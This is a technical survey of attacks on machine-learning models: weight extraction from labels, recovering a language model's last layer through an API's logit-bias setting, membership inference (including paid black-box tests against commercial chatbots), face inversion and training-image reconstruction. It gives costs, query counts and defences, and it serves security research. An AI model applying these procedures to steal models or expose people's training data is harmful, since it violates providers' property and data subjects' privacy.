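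*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) describes the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. The attack works out the signs from bends already collected, in most cases with no further queries. It copied digit and clothing classifiers that had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this doesn't show how often they would agree on real images. In two years, complete label-only attacks have progressed from networks with four hidden neurons to networks with 96.

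### Neurons that almost never switch

All of these attacks need to observe each neuron switch on or off. The attacker can leave out a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing, but one that is always on affects the next layer without ever producing a kink. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) show in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single always-on neuron can stop a label-only attack, because every later layer depends on its output.

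Ito and colleagues found always-on neurons in accurate trained networks, whereas Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found none in theirs. Ito and colleagues also observed that the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grows exponentially with depth. Suppose a search sees a neuron switch once in 1,000 tries in the third layer, and the rate falls tenfold with each further layer. Seeing a switch in the eighth layer would take 100 million tries. With such growth, the original label-only attack no longer runs in polynomial time. Its polynomial formula applies to networks whose neurons switch often.

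The always-on neuron affects where neurons in the next layer switch, so an attacker can still infer its contribution from their bends. The resulting copy behaves like the original as long as the neuron stays on, though its weights aren't exactly the same.

### Precision and size

The attacks assume that the target computes with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 decimal digits of precision, but deployed models usually use far less precise numbers. Near −10, 16-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart. In the worked example, a step of *h* = 0.001 from the point (4, 0) changes the output by 0.009 at most and usually by much less, so rounding would destroy most of the measurement. The attacker could take a larger step, but in a big network that would cross other kinks and mix the effects of different neurons. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of reading weights from a chip's power use, concludes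 that query-based recovery doesn't apply to its convolutional models, partly because they use 16-bit arithmetic.

Rounding the answers of a model that computes precisely gives less protection. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes an attack on a component of language models that computes a smooth function. Rounding the component's outputs to four decimal places cut the score for recovered weight directions to 0.33. The score rose to 0.92 when the attacker increased the step from 0.01 to 0.30, which made the real differences in output large compared with the rounding error.

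Developers can also train a network to resist extraction. TraintoDefend, for example, makes the weights of different neurons similar so that an attacker can't easily group measurements by neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that accounts for this similarity when grouping the measurements. The main remaining obstacles are the size and precision of ordinary models, which were not meant as defences.

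### The last layer of a production language model

Kink-based attacks can't copy a full language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out that such a model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a small amount. It also contains components the attacks can't handle, such as attention, and is far larger than any network these attacks have recovered. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore started from the model's output and recovered only the last layer.

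A language model reduces its prompt to a hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. Because so many scores are computed from so few numbers, most combinations of scores can never occur. In a model with a three-token vocabulary and a single hidden number, the matrix might be (2, −1, 3). The scores could then be (4, −2, 6) or (−2, 1, −3), but they would always be a multiple of (2, −1, 3). With two hidden numbers, all possible scores would lie in a plane.

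An attacker can find the hidden width by collecting the list of scores for each of many random prompts and counting how many of the lists are linearly independent (their rank). For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count grew with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048. The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, also gives the last layer's matrix, but with its columns mixed by an unknown square matrix.

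No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but also let users add a bias to any token's score. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues gave four tokens at a time a large bias, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. Subtracting the known bias gave the four original scores relative to the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered the full list, using one query for every four scores.

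| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the paper leaves out the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and nobody extracted their last layers. For ada, finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries, and recovering the layer took fewer than 20 million. The bills were small for that many queries because each query contained only a few tokens.

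In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option is to let users set a bias or see probabilities, but not both in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token, and the best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score. Removing the bias setting blocks every version of the attack that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe, but some customers use the setting to control the model's output.

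A sealed on-device model that returned scores for its whole vocabulary would be an easier target, since the attacker could skip the bias trick. If the model had a width of 2,048, the attack would need slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which would take under two minutes at 20 prompts a second.

### Which copies would support a gradient attack

An exact copy has the target's own gradients, so PGD should work on it as well as it did on the converted app models that Zhou and colleagues tested. However, researchers have copied only small classifiers this precisely, and attackers seldom need gradients to fool an undefended classifier. Square Attack averaged 73 queries per image on ResNet-50, so the 3 million queries used to copy the 100,480-parameter digit classifier would be enough to fool about 40,000 images. A copy would save queries sooner for attacks that need a specific wrong label. Ilyas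 and colleagues used a median of 11,550 queries for those attacks on Inception v3, so 3 million queries would cover only about 260 images. Both comparisons make copying look easier than it would be, because ResNet-50 and Inception v3 are far larger than the digit classifier and nobody has recovered either from queries.

Gradients gave attackers the largest advantage on adversarially trained image models and on NeuralHash. Existing methods for recovering exact weights from a model's answers are far from working on these models, so an attacker who wants their gradients still has to get the weights from a device or a leak.

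An attacker can use a distilled copy only as a surrogate for the target, and neither accuracy nor agreement measures how closely the copy's gradients match the target's. Copies that agree with the target only 56% to 58% of the time would probably be poor surrogates. A copy with 99% agreement might be a good one, but an attacker can find out only by trying attacks developed on it against the target.

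Stealing the last layer of a language model doesn't help an attacker run GCG, which needs gradients through every layer back to the prompt. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues know of no way to extend their method to the layer before it, and they see no immediate practical consequences of the last layer being stolen. But the layer's width hints at the model's total size, which the developer may have wanted to keep secret.

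## Telling whether a record was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a record the attacker already has, such as a patient's scan or a page of a novel, was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a patient's scan was in the training data can reveal their diagnosis. A publisher could use the same attack to check whether a company trained a model on the publisher's books.

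Training lowers a model's loss on the training records, so they usually have a lower loss than similar records outside the training set. An attacker can compute a record's loss from a single query if the model returns scores. Researchers disagree about whether the weights reveal anything more about which records were used in training.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The simplest attack calls a record a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 92% of new images correctly. The attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Some images are so easy that they get a low loss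 whether or not the model trained on them. The attack was always right about the 1% with the highest losses, so it could confidently identify some non-members but no members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore judge an attack by the share of members it flags (its true-positive rate) when it flags only a small share of non-members (a low false-positive rate).

Suppose an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in a model's training data:

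| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60% | 40% | 600 | 3,600 | 14% |
| Selective | 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 9 | 90% |
| Very selective | 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 0.09 on average | 99.6% |

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the broad attack would be right 60% of the time, the selective one 54% and the very selective one 51%. Ranking these attacks by average accuracy therefore reverses their order of usefulness to someone who wants to expose particular people.

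The last column also depends on how common members are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use this formula for it, where *p* is the share of members among the people the attacker checks, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates:

precision = *p* · TPR / [ *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR ]

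If only 1% of the people were members, the selective attack's precision would fall from 90% to 46%.

Many papers still report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like accuracy, the AUC averages over all records, so an attack that identifies a few members with certainty and guesses on all other records gets an AUC barely above 0.5.

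### When the loss is all an attacker needs

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under one assumption about training, the weights add nothing to the loss. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. They assumed that the probability of ending with weights θ depends only on the total loss over the training records *z*ᵢ:

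*P*(θ) ∝ exp[ −(1/*T*) · Σ ℓ(θ, *z*ᵢ) ]

Here ℓ(θ, *z*ᵢ) is the loss on one record, and the temperature *T* sets how random training is. At a low temperature, training nearly always ends close to the lowest possible total loss.

To test a record *z*, the attacker compares how probable the observed weights are if *z* was in the training data and if it wasn't. The two sums differ only by the term ℓ(θ, *z*), so everything else that involves the weights cancels. What remains is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it depends on *z* but not on θ. The logarithm of the ratio is:

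*s* = (1/*T*) · [ τ(*z*) − ℓ(θ, *z*) ]

where τ(*z*) is roughly the loss that models trained without *z* typically have on it. More exactly, it is −*T* times the logarithm of the average of exp(−ℓ/*T*) over such models. If a share *p* of candidate records are members, the probability that *z* is one is σ[ *s* + log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ], where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*). Since the attacker doesn't know the other training records, the full formula averages this over the possibilities.

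Suppose *T* is 0.5, half the candidates are members, and the model's loss on a record is 0.5. If models that weren't trained on the record typically have a loss of 2.0 on it, *s* is 3 and the record has a 95% probability of being a member. If the record is easy and their typical loss is 0.6, *s* is only 0.2 and the probability is 55%.

The score depends on the target's weights only through the target's loss on the record, which an attacker with score access can get by querying. The attacker can estimate τ(*z*) by training similar models, which takes data and computing time but no further access to the target.

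In one of their own experiments, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that an attack using the weights beat one using only the loss, which seems to contradict the theorem. They trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell trucks from boats. The white-box attack checked whether its weights differed from those of a separately trained model in the direction that training on the record would push them. With 400 images, this attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. But the loss threshold was the same for every record, whereas the theorem's attack adjusts it to each record's difficulty, so a better attack using only the loss might have done as well. The white-box attack also doesn't work on neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their weights arranged differently.

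### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) makes this adjustment for each record. It uses shadow models, which the attacker trains to learn how models like the target behave:

1. Train many shadow models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Get each shadow model's confidence *c* in the record's correct label and convert it to log[*c*/(1 − *c*)], which roughly follows a bell curve.
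3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. Query the target and calculate how much more likely its value is under the first curve than under the second.

If the curves centre on 6 for members and 2 for non-members, each with a standard deviation of 1, a target value of 5 is about 55 times as likely for a member. If the record is easy and the curves centre on 6 and 5.8, the same value is almost no evidence either way.

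At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Sablayrolles and colleagues' method, which adjusts for difficulty but doesn't fit bell curves, identified 1.7% and 7.4%. A plain loss threshold identified none. The selective attacks in the table of 10,000 people have the same rates as LiRA on CIFAR-10.

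The attack needs few queries. With one query per image it identified 5.6% of members, with two (the image and its mirror image) 7.5%, and with 18 the full 8.4%. Most of the computing time goes into training 256 shadow models, which takes about 26 hours at six minutes each. The operator of a hosted service that returns scores would notice nothing unusual, and a rate limit wouldn't stop the attack. Knowing the architecture also added little. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with shadow models of a different size, the true-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%.

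They also tested whether adding the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights would improve LiRA. This raised the AUC but gave no gain at low false-positive rates. One likely reason is that the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label, so its length adds little information beyond the loss. The length is also only one number, and an attacker with the weights can use the gradient's direction as well.

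Jebreel and colleagues doubt that such attacks threaten privacy much in practice. Among other conditions, they require a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member, and they count any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. LiRA meets the precision requirement at its strictest setting but falls into this demanding category. However, an attacker can use the same shadow models to test every record, so each record may need little computation. Carlini and colleagues found that unusual records, such as mislabelled images, are much easier to detect than typical ones, so a few people may face a serious risk even if the average detection rate is low.

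### What gradients and curvature add

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption behind the 2019 theorem. That assumption suits a training method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of records and doesn't shrink the steps to zero. So the weights keep moving around a minimum of the loss, and how far they move in each direction depends on how the loss curves there.

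The Hessian *H* describes this curvature. It is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which records how the slope for one weight changes as the other moves. Suri and colleagues derived the best membership score for a model trained this way. Without the small terms that come from regularisation (a penalty on large weights), it is:

score = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (1/η) · [ (1/*n*) · ‖*H*⁻¹*g*‖² + 2 · (*H*⁻¹*G*) · (*H*⁻¹*g*) ]

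Here ℓ is the loss on the record, *g* is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and *G* is the sum of the other training records' gradients divided by *n*, the size of the data set. The step size η and the momentum μ are training settings. The vector *H*⁻¹*g* shows how the weights would move if the record counted for more in training.

Suppose training has settled exactly at a minimum, where the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. If the record was one of them, the other gradients sum to −*g*, so *G* is −*g*/*n* and the bracket is −(1/*n*) · ‖*H*⁻¹*g*‖². If the record wasn't in the training data, the other gradients sum to zero without it, so *G* is zero and the bracket is +(1/*n*) · ‖*H*⁻¹*g*‖². The bracket therefore raises the score for members and lowers it for non-members. An attacker who sees only the loss can't compute *g*, *G* or *H*.

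Suri and colleagues turned this score into the Inverse Hessian Attack and compared it with LiRA, which had 127 reference models (the same thing as shadow models):

| Task | Attack | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase-100) | LiRA | 0.644 | 4.70% | 0.98% |
| | Inverse Hessian | 0.703 | 13.69% | 7.52% |
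| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | LiRA | 0.568 | 2.77% | 0.63% |
| | Inverse Hessian | 0.542 | 2.61% | 0.51% |
| Clothing photos (FashionMNIST) | LiRA | 0.578 | 2.98% | 0.63% |
| | Inverse Hessian | 0.594 | 4.06% | 0.89% |

On shopping records, the white-box attack found nearly eight times as many members as LiRA at the strictest setting. It did slightly better than LiRA on clothing photos and slightly worse on digits.

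These models were tiny. The shopping model had 32 hidden neurons (about 22,500 weights), the clothing model had six hidden neurons, and the digit model was a logistic regression. Size matters because the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For a model with a million weights, storing the Hessian alone would take about 4 terabytes.

For the shopping model, the Inverse Hessian Attack took 43 minutes and used 4.2 GB of memory to prepare the Hessian, then took 0.16 seconds per record. LiRA took 192 minutes to prepare, then 0.07 seconds per record. An approximate version of the Inverse Hessian Attack was just as accurate as the exact one and avoids storing the matrix, but it took 85 seconds per record, or almost 24 hours for 1,000 records.

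The attack also requires *G*, and therefore every other record in the training data. It performs far worse without those records, so Suri and colleagues present it as a tool for developers to audit their own models, not as a better attack for outsiders. Someone who copies a model from a phone would have the weights but rarely the rest of the training data.

Suri and colleagues gave the same extra records to a black-box attack to check whether the advantage came from the weights or from those records. The black-box attack trained 100 reference models for each record tested. On a smaller version of the shopping data, it had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack. This supports their view that the weights helped. But LiRA, another black-box attack, reached 0.767 without the extra records, so the first black-box attack was not the best possible. Suri and colleagues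 acknowledge that nobody knows how far the best white-box attack outperforms the best black-box one.

The two kinds of attack may also expose different people. When both had a false-positive rate of about 30%, LiRA flagged 65% of members and the Inverse Hessian Attack flagged 64%, but they gave the same answer for only 44% of members. Two unrelated attacks with those rates would agree on about 54%. An attacker with the weights and the other training records could run both attacks and might find members that one alone would miss.

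Differential privacy protects against both kinds of attack. The developer adds noise during training so that no single record can change the weights much. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. Sablayrolles and colleagues showed that seeing the weights can raise the probability that a record is a member by at most ε/4. If half the candidates are members and ε is 0.4, the attacker can be at most 60% sure that a given record is a member. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other training record.

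The noise makes the model less accurate. Carlini and colleagues found that very little noise could make LiRA no better than guessing, although the formal guarantee was then too weak to mean much. With this light noise, their best small CIFAR-10 classifier was 77.1% accurate, compared with 84.0% without noise.

### What scores add to labels

Sablayrolles and Suri disagree only about what the weights add once an attacker has scores. An attacker who sees only labels can use a cruder rule and call a record a member if the model labels it correctly.

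Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-101 trained on half of ImageNet. The label rule was right 76.3% of the time and a loss threshold was right 90.4% of the time. When they trained the model on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, which reduces memorisation, these figures fell to 65.4% and 68.0%. Scores may therefore add a lot or very little, depending on how the developer trained the model.

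The rule can't identify members with confidence, because it also flags every non-member that the model labels correctly. On a classifier that is 92% accurate on new images, its false-positive rate is 92%. More elaborate label-only attacks can match the average accuracy of some score-based attacks, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether they work at low false-positive rates.

### Language models

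For a language model, the scores are the probabilities it assigns to each token of the text under test, and the equivalent of a label is the text it writes. Membership inference is harder on language models than on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA on a small GPT-2 model that had trained on each sentence 20 times. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified only 1.4% of members. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) cites a later large-scale evaluation in which LiRA also performed modestly on GPT-2-style models trained on a more realistic amount of text.

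Some text-only attacks have matched attacks that use scores. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, ask the model to continue the first half of a document, usually 50 times, and measure how much of the real second half appears word for word in the continuations. They compare this with attacks they call white-box, but those attacks need only the model's loss or token probabilities, so the paper compares text access with score access.

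The result depends on the test. In WikiMIA, a common benchmark, the members are passages from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and the non-members are from articles written after 2023. An attack can therefore do well by recognising recent topics. Hallinan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing old and new versions of the same articles. The table gives AUCs for Meta's LLaMA-65B and for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned no scores that these attacks could use:

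| Benchmark | LLaMA-65B, best text-only attack | LLaMA-65B, best attack with scores | GPT-4o, best text-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (different articles) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard (versions of the same article) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The text-only attack did worse on the first benchmark and better on the second, harder one. Hallinan and colleagues report that it won on every model in the harder test, but their figures show a tie on LLaMA-30B. GPT-4o's fall from 0.83 to 0.55 suggests that much of the earlier success came from differences between old and new articles. The harder test may also understate the risk, because a new version of an article can repeat sentences from the old version that the model trained on.

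*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates the hidden word probabilities by repeated sampling. For each word in a text, the method gives the model everything before it, samples the next word many times and counts how often the right one appears. If the model gives the right word a 2% probability, ten samples will miss it 82% of the time, so the method also gives partial credit for words with similar meanings.

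The attack then repeats the measurement with other texts placed before the text under test, some known to be in the training data and some known not to be. These two kinds of text change the model's predictions differently depending on whether the model trained on the text under test. On WikiMIA passages of 32 tokens, the full attack had an average AUC of 0.848 across four open models, compared with 0.852 for ReCaLL, the best attack that uses the model's scores.

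This near tie doesn't mean that scores are worthless. ReCaLL puts only non-members in front of the text, while Niu and colleagues' full attack uses both kinds. They also tested simpler versions of their attack, which allow a closer comparison on Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models:

| Method | Passage length | AUC from text, 100 samples per word | AUC from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the passage alone | 32 tokens | 0.588 | 0.635 |
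| | 64 tokens | 0.554 | 0.600 |
| | 128 tokens | 0.620 | 0.652 |
| With non-members in front | 32 tokens | 0.755 | 0.861 |
| | 64 tokens | 0.772 | 0.898 |
| | 128 tokens | 0.762 | 0.874 |

When the methods were similar, attacks that used scores had an AUC 0.03 to 0.05 higher than text-only attacks in the simplest version, and 0.11 to 0.13 higher in the version with non-members in front. Adding known members brought the text-only attack's AUC to about 0.85 at each length. An attacker with scores could also add known members, but Niu and colleagues didn't include that in their comparison.

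Hiding the scores also makes the attack more expensive. With *M* samples per word and *L* words, Niu and colleagues' method takes about 3*ML* requests, because it measures each word with no text in front, with members and with non-members. If the model returned a probability for every word of the passage, three requests would be enough. They used ten samples per word on commercial models, which came to about 237,000 requests for the whole test, or roughly 1,000 per passage:

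| Model | Total cost | AUC | True positives at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | $267 | 0.910 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $78 | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $241 | 0.663 | 22.1% |

Testing a passage costs between about 30 cents and $1.20, a price that would deter someone who wanted to scan millions of documents but not someone checking a few. With a sealed phone model that answered one request a second, each passage would take about 17 minutes. On Pythia-6.9B, going from 10 to 100 samples per word raised the AUC for 32-token passages from 0.683 to 0.845.

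A false-positive rate of 5% is too high for confident accusations. If one in ten passages were a member, only 60% of those flagged on GPT-5-Chat would be members, and fewer on the other two models. The attacker also has to know some members and non-members in advance. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUC fell to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing, when 6 of the 14 example texts placed before the passage had the wrong label. When texts written by language models replaced the verified examples, the AUC was 0.753.

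There is much less evidence on what access to a language model's weights adds beyond access to its scores. Ranjan and colleagues' white-box attack, G-Drift, adjusts the weights in one small step to raise the loss on the text being tested. It then measures how much the model's output and internal activations shift, and a simple classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the text was in the training data. They tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and report large gains over attacks based on confidence or reference models.

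The test probably exaggerates the advantage. Ranjan and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the members to memorise the facts. Some of the non-members were questions with false answers, so a classifier could succeed partly by telling true statements from false ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect. According to its abstract, activations shift less for members, but according to its introduction, they shift more. A fairer test would use true, similar texts for both groups and give the score-based attack the same labelled examples as the classifier.

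## Reconstructing training data

Reconstruction attacks recover a training record, or something close to it, whereas membership inference can only confirm a guess about a record the attacker already has. An attacker can search for a face that a recognition model assigns to a chosen person, solve equations that relate a classifier's weights to its training data, or prompt a language model to recite text it has memorised. Searching for a face and prompting both work through queries, though the weights can help, while solving the equations requires the weights.

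### Searching for a face

A face-recognition model takes a photo and returns a score for each person it knows. In model inversion, the attacker looks for an image that gets a high score for one chosen person. Changing pixels freely tends to produce an adversarial example, not a face, so attackers search through an image generator, a network trained on public photos that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic face. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, write the search as:

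minimise over *z*: *L*(*M*(*G*(*z*)), *c*) + λ · *R*(*G*, *z*)

Here *z* is the list of numbers, *G*(*z*) is the face the generator makes from it, and *M* is the target model. The loss *L* is high when *M* doesn't assign the face to person *c*, and *R* penalises values of *z* that produce unrealistic faces. An attacker with the weights can backpropagate through the model and the generator to compute the gradient for every number in *z*, while an attacker without them has to query the model to find out whether a change to *z* helped.

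The generator makes the search much easier for an attacker who has only queries. Li and colleagues' generators take 512 numbers as input, so a finite-difference gradient would need 1,024 queries, compared with 301,056 for the pixels of a 224-by-224 colour image.

Their own black-box attack, SMILE, also uses a surrogate:

1. Send the target 2,500 generated faces and record its scores.
2. Retrain the last layers of a public face-recognition model to give the same scores.
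3. Run a gradient attack on this surrogate to find a face for the chosen person.
4. Improve that face with 1,000 more queries to the target, using a search that needs no gradients.

The surrogate is hard to train because random faces resemble a few people in the target's training data much more than the rest. When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 faces to a model trained to recognize 8,631 people, it assigned no faces to 65.9% of those people. SMILE compensates by giving more weight to people who rarely appear among the model's top predictions.

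The first 2,500 queries serve for every person the attacker wants to reconstruct, so the cost per person falls as the attacker adds targets. The table compares SMILE with two earlier black-box attacks, RLBMI and a version of Mirror, and with two white-box attacks, PPA and another version of Mirror. For white-box attacks, the counts are runs on the attacker's own copy. SMILE's success rates are ranges because they depend on the surrogate's architecture:

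| Attack | Access | Queries or runs, one person | Queries or runs, 50 people | Success, VGG16 | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | White-box | 24,000 | 995,000 | 98% | 100% | 57% |
| Mirror | White-box | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 82% | 63% | 61% |
| Mirror | Black-box | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| RLBMI | Black-box | 80,000 | 4 million | 71% | 43% | 0% |
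| SMILE | Black-box | 3,500 | 52,500 | 70–72% | 39–44% | 39–52% |

SMILE needs less than a twentieth of RLBMI's queries per person, but on VGG16 and ResNet-50 it succeeds only about as often. The best white-box attack has a higher success rate than SMILE by 26 percentage points on VGG16, 56 on ResNet-50 and 10 on SphereFace. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that each test covered only 49 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

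The two versions of Mirror give the cleanest measure of what gradients add. Both run the model the same number of times, but the black-box version replaces gradients with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates. Its success rate is 22 points lower on VGG16, 39 on ResNet-50 and 45 on SphereFace. PPA and SMILE are less evenly matched, because PPA runs the model nearly seven times as often, and SMILE improved when Li and colleagues gave it more queries.

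A better generator also narrows the gap. Li and colleagues tried two generators, and the table shows results with one of them. With the other, SMILE reached 69% to 74% on ResNet-50 and PPA reached 98%, so the gap shrank from 56 points to 24.

An attack counts as a success here if a second model, trained on the same people, also recognises the reconstructed face as the chosen person, so the attacker need not have recovered a particular photo. This measure can overstate success. Some of RLBMI's images were badly distorted, and Li and colleagues concluded that they were adversarial examples that also fooled the second model. On ResNet-50, where the success rates were similar, SMILE's faces were closer than RLBMI's to real photos of the person with one surrogate but not with the other.

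Defences widen the advantage of having the weights, as adversarial training did for attacks that fool classifiers. Li and colleagues tested four training methods against inversion, each at two settings. The white-box attack PPA succeeded on 35% to 94% of people, and the query-only attack SMILE on 6% to 31%. In the most lopsided case, the defence lowered the model's own accuracy by 3.7 points and left PPA at 84% and SMILE at 6%. Such training therefore protects a model shipped with readable weights much less than a hosted one.

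Li and colleagues cite a price of a tenth of a cent per query for commercial face recognition. At that price, reconstructing one person's face costs $3.50 with SMILE and $80 with RLBMI. On a sealed phone model that answers 20 queries a second, SMILE takes about 3 minutes and RLBMI about 67 minutes.

These attacks need scores, and they produce a typical face for each person, not the different photos in the training data. An attacker can instead train a second network to reconstruct a photo from the target's scores for it. This takes only black-box access, but the attacker must have the scores for that photo. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, cite a finding that classifiers recognised fewer than 2% of the faces from an early version, even though people could see the resemblance. They blame the training objective, which rewards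 matching every pixel equally and so neglects the features that identify a person. Their version adds a penalty for images that the classifier mislabels.

### Solving for the training images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from a classifier's weights. They used a theorem about networks trained to separate two classes. If the network fits every training example and training continues long enough, its weights θ approach, apart from their overall scale, a solution of:

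θ = Σ λᵢ · *y*ᵢ · ∇Φ(θ, *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a training image, *y*ᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and Φ is the network's output. The gradient ∇Φ is how much the output for that image would change with each weight. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative and are zero for every image except those closest to the decision boundary, so the network's weights are a weighted sum of the gradients for those images.

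In a linear classifier, ∇Φ is the image, so the weights are a weighted sum of training images. An attacker can't recover the individual images from that sum, because there is only one equation per pixel and many combinations of images give the same total. A larger network gives more equations, one for each weight. Haim and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which have about 4.07 million weights for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A training set of 500 such images contains 1.54 million colour values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

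To solve them, the attacker starts with random noise in place of each image and adjusts the images and multipliers to minimise:

‖θ − Σ λᵢ · *y*ᵢ · ∇Φ(θ, *x*ᵢ)‖²

The attacker also penalises negative multipliers and impossible pixel values. The attacker doesn't know how many training images there were, so they use more candidates than there could be training images, and the surplus candidates end up as noise or duplicates.

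Haim and colleagues trained one network on 500 handwritten digits and another on 500 CIFAR-10 photos, and recovered dozens of recognisable images from each. Ordinary model inversion on the same networks gave only blurry averages of each class. They warn that a medical device containing a model trained on patient records could expose those records.

The conditions favoured the attack, however. The networks started from unusually small weights and trained for a million passes over the data, both of which improved the reconstructions. Only images near the decision boundary came out well, and recovery became harder as the training set grew. Haim and colleagues ran the attack 100 times with different settings, producing about 100,000 candidates per network, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An actual attacker would have to identify the genuine reconstructions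 without having those images.

A year later, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to more than two classes. They recovered 101 training images reasonably well from a ten-class model and 40 from a two-class model, each trained on 500 images. The difference is probably because a model with more classes has more training images near a boundary. They also recovered images from a convolutional network and from a model trained on 5,000 images. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, often made reconstruction easier. Developers usually use it to reduce overfitting, so they might wrongly expect it to protect the data.

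Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple kind of network, the method finds an approximate copy of every training example if the network is wide enough and the attacker solves the optimisation exactly. The paper also narrows the search. Training changes the first layer's weights by combinations of the training images, so the attacker can look for the images among combinations of those changes. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces each unknown image from 3,072 numbers to 100. The tests still used only 10 or 100 photos.

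Tansley and colleagues' attack also needs the weights from before training. A thief who copies a model from a phone normally wouldn't have them, but many app developers fine-tune public models, whose starting weights anyone can get. Tansley and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so it is unclear whether the attack works on fine-tuned ones.

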